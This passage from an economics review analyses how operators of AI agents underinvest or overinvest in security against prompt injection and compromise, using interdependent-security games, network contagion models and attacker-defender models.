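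Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, object that no security technology protects perfectly, even against direct attacks. The objection is fair, especially for agents, because an attacker can keep trying new wordings. But imperfect protection mostly shifts the cost thresholds. If protection stops three quarters of direct attacks, and so three quarters of the breaches passed on to the other operator, both operators protect when it costs less than $135,000. They face a coordination problem between $135,000 and about $146,000, and a prisoner's dilemma from there to about $206,000.

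The assumption that operators know p and q is harder to defend. If p is 0.21 instead of 0.2, the coordination range moves from $180,000–$200,000 to $189,000–$210,000. A price of $205,000 then falls inside the range instead of above it, and the pair needs a different remedy. No survey of AI incidents is precise enough to tell these cases apart. An outsider might reasonably try assurance first because it is cheap, and turn to payments or rules if the operators still don't protect.

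### Filtering or refusing a partner

Airlines had little time to check transferred bags. Kunreuther and Heal make a similar assumption about computer networks, where a machine can guard against outside attacks but trusts its internal network. An operator of agents has more options, such as treating messages from a partner's agent as untrusted or requiring a phone call before its own agent accepts new bank details.

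Suppose protection now includes a filter that stops 80% of the breaches arriving from a partner. A then has more reason to protect when B doesn't. If B is unprotected, protection cuts A's expected loss from $280,000 to $20,000, so A should pay up to $260,000 for it. If B protects, there is nothing to filter, and protection is still worth $200,000 to A.

At a price of $230,000, exactly one operator will protect. That operator pays $250,000 in total and the other pays $200,000. Their combined $450,000 is the lowest possible total, but each would rather the other be the one to protect. Kunreuther and Heal find the same pattern with vaccination, where some people get the vaccine and others rely on them, even if everyone is identical. In this example the change happens once the filter stops more than 20% of incoming breaches, so even a mediocre filter can remove the coordination problem. Good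 filters may be hard to build, though, because a false invoice from a real supplier's agent can look exactly like a genuine one.

Refusing to deal with an unprotected partner has a different effect. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines that screen bags could publicly refuse bags from airlines that don't. If the connection between the two agents is worth $90,000 a year to each operator, a protected operator would rather cut off an unprotected partner than face a $100,000 expected loss from it. Two unprotected operators would stay connected, because the link adds only $80,000 to each one's expected loss.

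If protection costs $240,000, B now pays that amount if it matches A's protection and $290,000 if it doesn't, counting the lost connection. Joint protection has become an equilibrium. Going unprotected together is still one too, because an operator that protects alone pays $330,000 instead of $280,000. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination problem, which assurance can solve.

A's threat to refuse the connection works only if the connection has moderate value. If it were worth $10,000, B would hardly miss it. If it were worth $150,000, A would keep it despite the risk, and B would know that. For the same reason, a small firm can't put much pressure on a platform it depends on. A also has to find out whether B is protected, which usually requires a certificate or audit.

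### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that people find these games harder than the models assume. *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2009) studied the prisoner's dilemma with 520 subjects, mostly undergraduates. Each subject and a stranger decided ten times in a row whether to invest in protection, then changed partners and started again. More than half of the subjects played eight of these ten-round games.

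In one version the losses were certain. Protection cost 12 units of play money. Each player lost 10 units if exactly one of them had not invested, and 16 if neither had. Skipping protection was always cheaper for the individual, but both players did better if both invested than if neither did. In the other versions, failing to invest only sometimes led to a loss. Subjects were much more likely to invest when the losses were certain. When losses were uncertain, they reacted to luck as well as to their partner's choices. A player who had skipped protection while the partner paid for it was less likely to invest in the next round if no loss had occurred. Similarly, an operator that neglects its agent's security and goes a year without a breach might become less likely to invest.

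Some subjects in the uncertain versions saw what their partner had chosen, while others saw only the partner's payoff. Overall investment was similar in both groups, so revealing a partner's choices may not alone change investment much. However, a loss to one player always hit the other too, a tighter link than most operators have. The stakes were also small. Each session paid out the winnings of only one randomly chosen pair, an average of $25.55 a person, on top of a fixed fee.

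Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, tested the coordination problem with 95 students at the University of Colorado. Groups of seven played 15 rounds in which everyone protecting and nobody protecting were both equilibria. Each player received 30 cents a round, could lose 24 of them, and could buy protection for 4 cents. Protection was worth buying, on average, only if at least five of the other six players bought it.

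Groups reached either equilibrium in only about 3% of rounds. In a simpler version, where both options were free and players only had to pick the less risky one, they did so in 10%. The rate fell back to 4% when they returned to the original game, so the complexity of the decision seems to explain part of the difficulty. Shafran adds that *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats* (Hess, Holt and Smith, 2025), which dates from 2007, also found that players often failed to coordinate when they chose at the same time.

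Shafran's subjects also reacted to luck. Those who had gone unprotected and suffered a loss were about 9 percentage points more likely to protect in the next round. Subjects were no more likely to protect after a round in which protection would have been the best choice. But a player who protected when everyone else did gained less than a cent a round on average, so the subjects had little reason to work out the best choice.

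The experiment also compared two subsidies. Halving the price for everybody raised the share of players who protected by about 26 percentage points. Shafran imitated full subsidies for two members of a group of seven by letting the other five play as if those two always protected. This raised the share by only 6 to 9 points, and the effect was statistically significant in only some analyses. The small effect is not strong evidence against tipping, because two players were too few to tip the group. Each of the other five still needed three of the remaining four to protect before protection was worthwhile. In Heal and Kunreuther's example, C's decision alone made protection worthwhile for A, whatever B did.

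People also misjudge the probabilities themselves. Abdallah (2022), in *Effects of Behavioral Decision-Making in Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Security Resource Allocation*, studies this with mathematical models and human subjects. The models use the economist Drazen Prelec's formula to turn a true probability p into a perceived one, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α). People judge probabilities correctly when α is 1, but overestimate small ones and underestimate large ones when it is lower.

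With α = 0.5, the formula makes a 10% risk feel like 22%, a 20% risk like 28% and a 28% risk like 32%. If B protects, A can eliminate its 20% risk and should be willing to pay up to about $281,000 to do so. If B doesn't, A can only cut its risk from 28% to 10%, which feels like a drop of 10 percentage points and is worth about $104,000. The coordination range, which was $20,000 wide, is now about $177,000 wide, from $104,000 to $281,000.

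At $240,000 the operators no longer see a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance could persuade both to protect. At $150,000, two operators who judged risks correctly would both protect, but these two might not. One operator's misjudgement can also help the other. In one of Abdallah's examples, a defender who judges risks correctly benefits from the spending of a partner who would have spent nothing had it judged them correctly too. It is less clear whether firms misjudge risks as badly as individuals do, since a firm can hire someone to calculate them.

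## Many operators: how protections combine and where investment falls short

When many operators rely on the same defences, the amount each one spends depends on how their protections combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) describes three cases, which Jack Hirshleifer had earlier analysed for public goods (goods that benefit people whether or not they pay). Under total effort, everyone's security depends on the sum of their spending. Under weakest link, it depends on the operator that spends least, and under best shot, on the one that spends most.

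Suppose the manufacturer is one of ten identical operators, and a breach would cost each of them $1,000,000. The breach probability is still 0.6/(0.00001z + 1), but z is now the sum, the smallest or the largest of the ten operators' investments, depending on how their protections combine.

| | Equilibrium | Breach probability | Social optimum | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total effort** | $145,000 in total | 24.5% | $675,000 in total | 7.7% |
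| **Weakest link** | Any equal amount from $0 to $145,000 each | 60% to 24.5% | $145,000 each | 24.5% |
| **Best shot** | One operator spends $145,000 | 24.5% | One operator spends $675,000 | 7.7% |

### Shared threat reports

Pooling threat reports is close to the total-effort case. Each operator sends the planted instructions it has caught to a common filter, and every new example helps all ten. The manufacturer weighs each dollar it spends against only its own savings, so it stops once the group's total reaches $145,000. The other nine do the same, so the group as a whole spends only what one firm would spend alone.

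If the operators differ, the one with the most to gain per dollar pays for everything and the rest free ride. Varian points out that this may be the wrong operator. A bank with a lot to lose might pay for all the testing even though a security firm in the group could do it for half the price.

The shortfall also grows with the number of operators. Total investment in equilibrium stays at $145,000 however many there are, while the optimal total rises from $246,000 for two operators to $675,000 for ten and $2.35 million for a hundred.

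### A tool that anyone can poison

Now suppose the ten operators jointly run a tool whose description every connected agent reads, and each operator has a password for editing that description. An attacker who steals the worst-guarded password can plant an instruction that reaches all ten agents. Any operator that spends more than the lowest spender wastes the difference, so all ten spend the same amount, somewhere between zero and $145,000.

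An operator gains nothing by free riding here, because cutting its own spending exposes it as much as it exposes the others. When the operators are identical, the best equilibrium is also the social optimum, whatever the size of the group. Reaching that equilibrium is difficult, because no operator wants to spend $145,000 if one of the other nine might spend nothing.

Differences in cost also cause underinvestment. Suppose the tenth operator has to pay twice as much as the others for the same protection. It stops at a level that would cost the others about $73,000, and they have no reason to go beyond it, so the breach probability is 35%, compared with 26% at the social optimum. Moving to the optimum would save the other nine a total of about $262,000 and cost the tenth about $31,000, so the nine would gain by paying part of its cost. Varian finds that reliability falls as a weakest-link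 group grows, because larger groups are more likely to include a member with very high costs. He also finds that reliability rises as a total-effort group grows.

In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) describe security across a network of AI agents as a public good, because an operator pays the full cost of monitoring but receives only a fraction of the benefit. They also argue that the least secure component may limit everyone's security, since one tool server with poisoned definitions compromises every agent that connects to it. They conclude that good behaviour by the major firms is not enough and that voluntary frameworks are unlikely to provide adequate protection.

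The public-good argument supports their doubts about voluntary frameworks better than the weakest-link argument does. Similar operators who trust one another can reach the optimum voluntarily when security depends on the weakest link, but not when it depends on total effort. The poisoned server is also an imperfect example of a weakest link, because it harms only the agents that connect to it. A server with ten thousand users therefore deserves much more attention than one with ten. This is a reason to concentrate on major suppliers, although minor ones can still do harm.

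### One party finds the flaw

Only one operator needs to find a flaw in widely used agent software. If that operator publishes a fix, the others gain nothing by repeating the search. This is a best-shot game, and in equilibrium one operator does all the searching.

Best shot can have an equilibrium that total effort lacks, although Varian treats the two as equivalent, with the party that gains most per dollar doing the work. Suppose A would lose $1,000,000 in a breach and B would lose $1,500,000. Acting alone, A would spend $145,000 and B $200,000. Under total effort, B spends $200,000 and A spends nothing, because B would make up the difference if A spent less than $200,000. Under best shot, B can't add to A's search and would have to pay for a full search of its own. If A has already spent $145,000, B faces an expected loss of $367,000 if it relies on A, compared with a total cost of $500,000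 if it does its own search. So it is also an equilibrium for A to do all the work.

B can get the same result under total effort by committing to its budget first. If B announces that it will spend nothing, A spends $145,000, and the breach probability is 24.5% instead of 20%. Varian shows that acting in sequence never improves reliability under total effort and sometimes reduces it. Under weakest link, acting in sequence helps because the first operator knows that the second will match its effort, so they reach the best equilibrium. A platform that announces its security budget early could therefore reassure the firms that share a tool with it if security depends on the weakest link, or leave them paying for the common filter if it depends on total effort.

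### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost at the social optimum, so a value of 1 means that independent choices add nothing to the group's cost. For the ten operators with a common filter, spending and expected losses total $2.59 million in equilibrium and $1.45 million at the optimum, a ratio of 1.79. The ratio is 1.07 with two operators and 5.13 with a hundred.

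With identical operators and total effort, the ratio can't exceed the number of operators, n. Let X be the group's total spending and ℓ(X) one operator's expected loss. The group's cost, nℓ(X) + X, is at least ℓ(X) + X and at most n times that sum. The equilibrium total minimises ℓ(X) + X, so the optimal cost is at least this minimum and the equilibrium cost is at most n times it. In these examples, the ratio is far below n.

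The measure doesn't show what causes the loss. For the tool that anyone can poison, the ratio is 1.54 in the worst equilibrium, where nobody spends anything, and 1 in the best, so assurance alone could recover the whole loss. For the common filter, assurance would recover nothing, because every equilibrium has the same total cost.

### Preventing breaches or limiting one's own loss

So far the operators could only spend on preventing breaches. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) also let them spend on limiting their own losses, which economists call self-insurance. Backups are the usual example, and the manufacturer's arrangement with its bank for recalling transfers is another. They treat prevention as a public good and self-insurance as a private one, and examine how the incentive to buy each changes with factors such as network size.

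The shared tool shows why size matters. Suppose an operator can pay $450,000 for an arrangement that covers its whole loss after a breach. If all ten operators protect the tool, each faces a total cost of about $390,000, so prevention is cheaper. If any operator spends nothing on protection, the others' protection is wasted, and the arrangement is worth buying.

Suppose the manufacturer thinks each of the others is 95% likely to protect the tool. With one other operator, prevention has an expected cost of about $408,000, and the manufacturer chooses it. With nine others, the chance that all of them protect the tool is only 63%, which raises the expected cost of prevention to about $521,000, so the manufacturer buys the arrangement instead. It then has no reason to guard its own password and becomes the weakest link that the others feared. Slight doubts about each member can end prevention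 in a large group.

Real players may not settle on any of these outcomes. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang ran a pilot laboratory study of a similar game, reported in *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, and found that people experimented with their choices and rarely converged. A pilot is weak evidence, but its results are consistent with the larger coordination experiments in the previous section.

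### How far an operator's failures reach

In Varian's model, all operators share one outcome, but in most networks an operator endangers some parties and not others. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model this in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* for financial firms whose agents can pass a compromise along a chain of connections. They work at the Federal Reserve, write in a personal capacity and describe the work as preliminary.

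Each firm i chooses a level of prevention cᵢ between 0 and 1 at a cost of κcᵢ²/2, so each further increase costs more than the last. Incidents start at firm i at a rate λ₀(1 − cᵢ), where λ₀ is the rate without prevention. Each link adds a fraction t of a firm's incidents to the firm at the other end, where t is the contagion strength. A chain of two links passes on a fraction t², a chain of three t³, and so on. Each incident costs a firm w.

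Two sums over these chains determine the result. Mᵢ counts an incident at firm i once, plus whatever returns to i through loops in the network. zᵢ counts the same incident's effect on every firm, including i. As long as the answers are below 1,

equilibrium prevention = (wλ₀/κ) × Mᵢ,

optimal prevention = (wλ₀/κ) × zᵢ.

A firm accounts for the harm that returns to it but ignores harm to others. Its investment shortfall is therefore proportional to zᵢ − Mᵢ, which measures its reach to others through every possible path.

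Suppose a contractor tests agents for five operators and holds login details for all of them. A compromise at the contractor can spread to each operator with strength 0.2, but the operators can't pass a compromise back to the contractor or to each other. For the contractor, M is 1 and z is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the optimal level of prevention is twice the equilibrium level. If wλ₀ is $100,000 and κ is $250,000, the contractor chooses a prevention level of 0.4, while the optimal level is 0.8.

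| Contractor's prevention | Cost | Contractor's saving | Saving for the five operators | Net gain to all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| 0.8 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

Doubling prevention quadruples its cost, which eliminates the contractor's $20,000 net gain. The operators together gain $40,000, so they could compensate the contractor and still be better off. The operators' own prevention is already optimal because their failures don't affect anyone else.

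If compromises could also travel from the operators back to the contractor, the contractor would bear some of the harm it causes. It would choose 0.5, but the optimum would rise to 1. The operators would also invest too little, choosing 0.42 instead of 0.6, because a breach at one could reach the others through the contractor.

The example assumes that the contractor loses as much per incident as its clients do, which probably overstates its loss. A supplier may lose only a contract when a client loses the money in its accounts. If the contractor's own loss were a quarter as large, it would choose 0.1, while the optimum would be 0.5. The model predicts the largest shortfalls for shared suppliers, because an incident at one can affect many clients while its own losses are limited.

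### The 200-firm simulation

Nagaraj and Lee also simulate a network of 200 firms with an average of six outgoing links each and a contagion strength of 0.12. A firm's reach averages 0.72 through direct links and 2.47 through all paths. More than two thirds of the harm that firms ignore therefore falls on parties they don't deal with directly, so an operator that checked only its immediate partners would miss most of it.

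When each firm in the model must meet a minimum level of prevention, set at that firm's own social optimum, expected harm across the network falls by 39.1%. But the firms also have to pay for the extra prevention, and the paper's formulas and parameters imply that it costs nearly two thirds as much as the harm it avoids. The total cost of harm and prevention therefore falls by only about 14%, which corresponds to a price of anarchy of about 1.16.

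The parameters are illustrative, so the simulation confirms the mathematics but doesn't estimate the effect of any actual rule. Nagaraj and Lee recommend setting each firm's minimum requirement by its position in the network instead of its standalone risk. This requires a regulator to know the whole network of connections, including those between firms it doesn't supervise. Even a rough version, with stricter requirements for suppliers that have many clients, would follow the model better than one standard for all firms.

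### Why these firms have nothing to coordinate

Nagaraj and Lee draw a stronger conclusion from the same theorem. In their model, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, so the firms have no better equilibrium to move to. Assurances, industry meetings and tipping would therefore all fail. Only cutting the connections or requiring more prevention would close the gap.

This follows from the way the model adds up incidents. A firm's incident rate, or hazard, is

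λ₀(1 − cᵢ) + t × (the combined rates of the firms that can reach it).

The firm's own prevention appears only in the first term, and other firms' prevention affects only the second. Because the formula adds the two terms, one more unit of prevention always removes the same number of incidents. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) distinguishes protection that benefits others from protection that increases their incentive to protect themselves. Assuming a linear hazard allows the first effect but rules out the second.

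The coordination problem in the two-operator model depended on losses that can happen only once. With a linear hazard, losses add up, so Nagaraj and Lee's claim fits repeated thefts better than one-off disasters.

When incidents are rare, two seldom happen to the same firm, so the linear formula is a good approximation even for one-off losses. In the simulation, however, the average firm in the 200-firm network would suffer nearly 0.9 incidents per period without prevention. If each firm could lose only once, overlapping incidents would matter, and the firms might have a reason to coordinate.

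The formula also assumes that a firm's protection only stops incidents from starting there, so a compromise can pass through a fully protected firm as easily as through an unprotected one. That assumption would not hold for an operator that filters messages from its partners' agents.

Models with other forms of contagion give different answers. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008) treats a breach as an epidemic and finds two possible situations. In one, firms free ride once the network is fairly secure. In the other, nobody invests, because a few early investors don't make the network safe enough for the next firm to find protection worthwhile. Better security technology can also lead some firms that had invested to start free riding in this model. Nagaraj and Lee's theorem is good evidence that externalities alone can cause a shortfall, but it doesn't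 rule out coordination problems in real networks.

### When some operators spend too much

Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), in *Network Security and Contagion*, assume that protection works against both direct attacks and infections from neighbours. If party i is immune with probability qᵢ and an infection reaches it with probability Pᵢ, its chance of infection is (1 − qᵢ)Pᵢ. When others protect themselves, Pᵢ falls, and because the two terms are multiplied, so does the value of i's own protection. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes.

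Whatever the others choose, each party invests less than would be best for the group. But if one party invests too little, its neighbours face more danger and may respond by investing more than they would at the social optimum.

Suppose a platform's agent connects to four suppliers' agents, which don't connect to each other. Each year an attacker hits one of the five at random, and a breach spreads to every unprotected party it can reach. A breach costs each infected party $1,000,000, and complete protection costs $300,000.

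| Who protects | Expected infections | Protection | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four suppliers | 0.2 | $1,200,000 | $200,000 | $1,400,000 |
| The platform | 0.8 | $300,000 | $800,000 | $1,100,000 |
| All five | 0 | $1,500,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 |

The first two rows are both equilibria. If the suppliers protect themselves, the platform faces only a 20% risk of a direct attack and doesn't buy protection. Without protection, each supplier would face a 40% risk from attacks on itself and on the platform, so it buys protection. The suppliers overinvest, so the group has fewer infections than at the social optimum but a higher total cost. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) cites a more general result on public goods in networks, that there is always an equilibrium in which some parties make the full effort and the others free ride.

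Acemoglu and colleagues make the same point with a five-party star in which parties can choose partial protection. They report 0.16 expected infections in equilibrium and 0.64 at the optimum. Their printed cost function doesn't support this example, because an outer party could reduce its total cost by lowering its immunity from 1 to about 0.45. With a simpler cost function, q²/2, the outer parties still choose too much immunity in equilibrium, about 0.37 compared with 0.2 at the optimum, while the centre chooses 0.7 rather than the optimal 1. Expected infections are now higher in equilibrium than at the optimum, even though four of the five parties overinvest.

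A uniform minimum would be a poor remedy for the platform and its suppliers. Requiring all five to protect themselves would raise the total cost to $1.5 million, more than in either equilibrium. Requiring only the platform to do so would lower it to $1.1 million, because the suppliers would then stop paying for protection. This result agrees with Nagaraj and Lee's advice to ask more of well-connected firms. It also implies that other operators should sometimes spend less, which can't happen in their model.

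### Conditions for underinvestment

Acemoglu and colleagues identify cases in which parties still underinvest. The simplest is a symmetric network, where all parties have the same costs and, on average, the same position. If they all invest the same amount in equilibrium, that amount never exceeds the optimum, since they can't all be responding to someone else's shortfall.

Their broader results also require that the cost of one more unit of immunity, multiplied by (1 − q), always rise with q. Under this condition, a party spends more on protection as the surrounding danger grows, but never so much more that its own chance of infection falls. All-or-nothing protection doesn't meet the condition, but the manufacturer's breach formula does, because each further reduction in risk becomes much more expensive.

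Under that condition, expected infections are at least as high in equilibrium as at the optimum if the network is a tree, which has no loops. The same holds for symmetric networks and for groups of symmetric networks joined without loops, and it holds approximately for large networks where loops near any one party are rare. These results compare infections across the whole network, so an individual operator may still overinvest.

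The condition on costs seems reasonable for prompt injection, since an operator can rarely eliminate the last few percent of risk. It is less plausible for permissions, where an operator can sometimes remove a whole category of risk by withdrawing the agent's access to payments. Real networks of agents also contain many loops, as when two suppliers use the same platform and trade with each other. The results no longer guarantee that infections exceed the optimum in such networks, though they don't prove that overinvestment occurs.

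### Attackers who choose the weakest target

The results above assume that attacks hit random targets. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an attacker who sees each party's protection and picks a target to cause the most damage. An operator that improves its protection then makes an attack on somebody else more likely. Its spending still reduces the spread of infections, but the added risk to others can outweigh that benefit.

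In their example with two connected parties, the social optimum is an immunity of 0.63 each. If attacks were random, each party would choose about 0.59. If the attacker can choose between them, both overinvest, going above 0.63, because each hopes to be the less attractive target. Neither succeeds, since they end up equally protected.

In symmetric networks, the paper proves that parties overinvest if concentrating attacks on one of them takes the attacker little extra effort, and underinvest if it takes a lot. An attacker can learn about a purchasing agent's defences by sending it a few harmless test e-mails and watching how it responds. Operators whose agents read messages from strangers may therefore be closer to the overinvestment case than operators whose agents work only on internal systems.

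## Attackers who respond to defences

An attacker who can choose between targets can also decide how hard to try, or not to attack at all. The Gordon-Loeb model leaves this out because it fixes the probability of an attack. In their preprint *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) let the attacker set its effort after seeing the operator's defences. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other observes the commitment and responds. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, considers such games especially relevant when a defender can set up protection before the attacker acts.

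Suppose the purchasing agent has an undiscovered flaw, such as a wording that makes it obey a planted instruction. The manufacturer's testers and a thief are both looking for it. If the testers find it first, the manufacturer fixes the agent and loses nothing. If the thief finds it first, he profits until the manufacturer notices and repairs the agent. The manufacturer can buy a higher discovery rate, m, so that its testers tend to find the flaw sooner. It can also buy a higher repair rate, u, which shortens the time the thief has to exploit the flaw.

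The table starts from the paper's baseline, where m and u are both 1, and gives the probability that the thief gets in first.

| | Thief's effort stays the same | Thief adjusts his effort |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 50% |
| Discovery rate doubled | 33% | 29% |
| Repair rate doubled | 50% | 29% |
| Both doubled | 33% | 0% |

In the model, faster repair limits the damage from a break-in. It also makes break-ins less profitable, so the thief searches less and succeeds less often. An operator that relied on a breach probability estimated from last year's attacks would miss this second effect and undervalue repair.

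### The point at which attack stops

Let a be the thief's effort and r his search productivity, so that he finds the flaw at rate ra. He beats the testers with probability ra/(ra + m). He then keeps his access for an average time of 1/u and gains v per unit of time. Each unit of effort costs c, which he pays in advance. His expected profit is

(v/u) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

The first bit of effort earns vr/(mu) per unit, and every further bit earns less. An attack is therefore not worth starting if vr/(mu) is no more than c, which means

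mu ≥ vr/c.

The right-hand side, θ, is the thief's gain times his search productivity, divided by his search cost. If mu is below θ, the thief adds effort until the gain from the last unit equals its cost, c. At that point ra + m = √(θm/u), and the probability of a compromise is 1 − √(mu/θ). In the baseline v is 4 and r and c are 1, so θ is 4 and the probability is one half. The manufacturer can stop the attack by raising m to 4, by raising u to 4, or by raising both to 2.

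Attackers can increase their effort even when the defences are working. When u is 1, raising m from 0.25 to 1 increases the thief's effort from 0.75 to 1, because he has to search harder to compete. But his chance of winning the race falls from 75% to 50%.

### When deterrence is worth buying

Majumdar and Chavan use abstract units and describe their parameters as illustrative. If one unit of money is $10,000 and one unit of time is a week, then in the baseline the thief gains $40,000 and the manufacturer loses $80,000 for each week that the agent is compromised. Without further protection, the agent has a 50% chance of being compromised, and a compromise lasts a week on average, so the manufacturer's expected loss is $40,000.

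The manufacturer's best choice depends on what it costs to raise each rate by one.

| Price of discovery | Price of repair | Best m | Best u | Compromise probability | Spending plus expected loss | Cost of full deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $70,000 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | $40,000 | $72,300 |
| $15,000 | $20,000 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1/3 | $30,300 | $34,300 |
| $5,000 | $20,000 | 4 | 1 | 0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

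The manufacturer should add no protection if discovery costs at least $20,000 and repair costs at least $60,000. Full deterrence is best if discovery costs $10,000 or less, or if repair costs $2,500 or less. At all other prices, the manufacturer should buy some protection and accept that the thief will keep trying.

In the second row, deterrence costs $34,300, which is less than the $40,000 the manufacturer would expect to lose by doing nothing. But the manufacturer does better by spending $14,000 and accepting a one in three chance of a compromise, which leaves an expected loss of $16,300. Close to the deterrence threshold, each extra unit of discovery costs $15,000 but saves only $10,000. Majumdar and Chavan credit Austin Ebel and Debasis Mitra with distinguishing the spending that discourages an attack from the spending that is best for the defender. Ebel and Mitra analysed a "price of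 deterrence" in 2024.

Losses outside the firm can change which choice is best. Suppose each week of compromise also costs the manufacturer's suppliers $80,000. Extra discovery near the threshold is then worth $20,000 per unit to the manufacturer and suppliers together, so full deterrence would be best for the group. The manufacturer still counts only its own losses and stops at the one in three chance. This choice costs the group $46,700, while full deterrence would cost $34,300.

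Cheaper repair may not make compromises less likely. If discovery costs $15,000 and the price of repair falls from $40,000 to $20,000, the manufacturer buys faster repair and cuts back on discovery. The probability of a compromise stays at one third, so a regulator that counted incidents would miss the improvement, which is a fall in the expected time under the thief's control from 2.0 days to 1.4.

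Majumdar and Chavan also vary the attacker's costs, which matters if AI makes attacks cheaper. They set the price of discovery at $6,000 and of repair at $12,000, in the same units. If a unit of search costs the thief $40,000 or more, the existing defences deter him. Between $6,000 and $40,000, the operator should buy full deterrence. Below $6,000, it should let some attacks continue. When attacks are very cheap, it should concentrate on ending compromises quickly. At $1,250, for example, it should put all its extra money into repair, for a total cost of $41,000, compared with $65,700 if it could buy only discovery.

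This advice assumes that harm builds up over time. A thief who needs only one transfer gets his money in seconds, so faster repair doesn't reduce his gain unless the bank can still recall the payment. The game also covers only one flaw. Majumdar and Chavan prove that repeated testing eventually closes every attack in a fixed, finite list, provided that repairs work and later updates preserve them. If the list keeps growing, some attack may always be open, so the operator has to keep repeating the race.

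In their model, a deterred attacker also earns nothing and has no second operator to rob. If he could rob another operator instead, the manufacturer would be just as safe, but part of its saving would come at that operator's expense.

### Defences that attackers wear down

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) assumes that attackers study the defences an operator has deployed and make them less effective. For example, if a filter detects one kind of planted instruction, the attacker invests in evading that filter. In the race, by contrast, the thief's search does not affect the quality of the manufacturer's defences. Bono's paper contains no data on real attacks.

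Bono writes the breach probability as

q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + D)].

Here q₀ is the breach probability before either side invests in AI, h measures how much AI strengthens the attack, and D is the strength of the AI defence. The attacker's investment raises h and lowers D. Suppose q₀ is 20% and the operator buys a defence with D = 9, which cuts the probability to 2.4%. If the attacker doubles the strength of the attack, the probability rises to 4.8%. If the attacker also halves D, it rises to 8.3%. The defence is still worth having, because the doubled attack would succeed 33% of the time without it.

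An attacker gains more from wearing down a large defence than a small one. In Bono's examples with moderate erosion, attack investment therefore rises at first as the operator adds protection, and falls only once the defence is so strong that attacking is not worthwhile. An operator that judged a new filter by how attackers reacted in the first months might give up on it too early.

The two sides in this model choose at the same time, and Bono claims that they have at most one equilibrium in which both invest. His proof has a gap because it puts the operator's response into the attacker's profit before maximising it, which describes an attacker who moves first. The claim does hold for his main example, in which defence effectiveness falls in proportion to 1/(1 + βa), where a is now the attacker's AI investment and β is the speed of erosion. As a rises along the operator's response curve,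 the attacker's gain from a further unit falls steadily, so it can equal the cost of that unit only once. Bono also shows that if there is only one equilibrium, gradual adjustment by both sides leads to it from any starting point. An operator that delays investing then reaches the same equilibrium but suffers more breaches on the way.

### Pooling signals across attack surfaces

Agents take in material through many attack surfaces, such as e-mails, attachments, chat messages and tool descriptions. If the operator has a fixed capacity for analysing warning signs, each new surface leaves less for the others. Bono's main result concerns how far pooling can make up for this. Let γ be the share of what the operator learns on one surface that also helps it on another. With N surfaces, each gets a fraction

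[1 + γ(N − 1)]/N

of the full analytical capacity.

| Attack surfaces | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 55% | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 51% | 100% |

With complete pooling, the number of surfaces no longer affects how much a unit of defence achieves relative to a unit of attack. Even slight pooling (γ = 0.1) gives each of a hundred surfaces about eleven times the capacity it would have alone.

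Extra surfaces still raise an operator's overall risk under complete pooling, although Bono is right that, as measured by the ratio, pooling "completely neutralize[s]" the attacker's advantage from them. With the earlier defence of D = 9 and an attacker who has not yet invested in AI, an operator with one surface has a 2.4% chance of a breach. With ten surfaces, the chance of at least one breach is 71% without pooling and 22% with complete pooling, which is still nine times the risk of a single surface. Closing surfaces that the agent doesn't need therefore remains worthwhile.

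Bono also treats γ as given and leaves out the cost of raising it. An operator may find it easy to pool e-mail and attachment alerts in one system, but hard to use a planted instruction seen in an e-mail to recognise one in a tool description. Pooling helps even less if an attacker compromises a tool supplier. Bono notes that pooled signals can't stop the initial compromise from reaching the supplier's customers, though they can help detect how the attacker uses it.

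Better pooling can also change the attacker's methods. Bono compares a complex attack that uses several surfaces with a simple attack that uses one. The complex attack is more powerful but leaves related traces on each surface. Above some level of pooling, the attacker prefers the simple attack, but the proof assumes that complex attacks are worthwhile without pooling and not worthwhile with enough of it. He adds that an attacker after a very valuable target will keep attacking by simpler means. This is displacement, where protection moves an attacker's effort to another target or method instead of ending it.

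### Private defence and shared warnings

Bono argues that operators spend too much on their own defences and too little on shared information, because one operator's defences displace attacks onto others. He says he has not derived this from a model with several operators, so it is a conjecture, unlike the results on pooling within one firm.

The first half assumes that an attacker picks the operator with the highest expected return, so a new defence at the manufacturer sends the attacker to a competitor, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' overinvestment result. The argument weakens if some attackers give up instead, because the manufacturer's defence then prevents some harm as well as moving the rest to competitors.

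The second half rests on ordinary public-good reasoning. Suppose a thief sends one harmless-looking test e-mail to each of ten operators. None of the ten has reason to worry, but anyone who saw all ten messages would recognise a campaign. Each operator still has too little reason to report its message, just as it had too little reason to pay for the common filter in the total-effort game. Sharing may be close to adequate where reporting takes almost no effort or money, and Bono does not estimate the shortfall.

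Unlike private defence, shared warnings lower the thief's return at every member of the group at once, so he gains nothing by moving from one member to another. He can still move to operators outside the group. A small group might therefore displace more theft than it deters, while a scheme open to nearly everyone would leave him few other targets.

### Shared systems as targets

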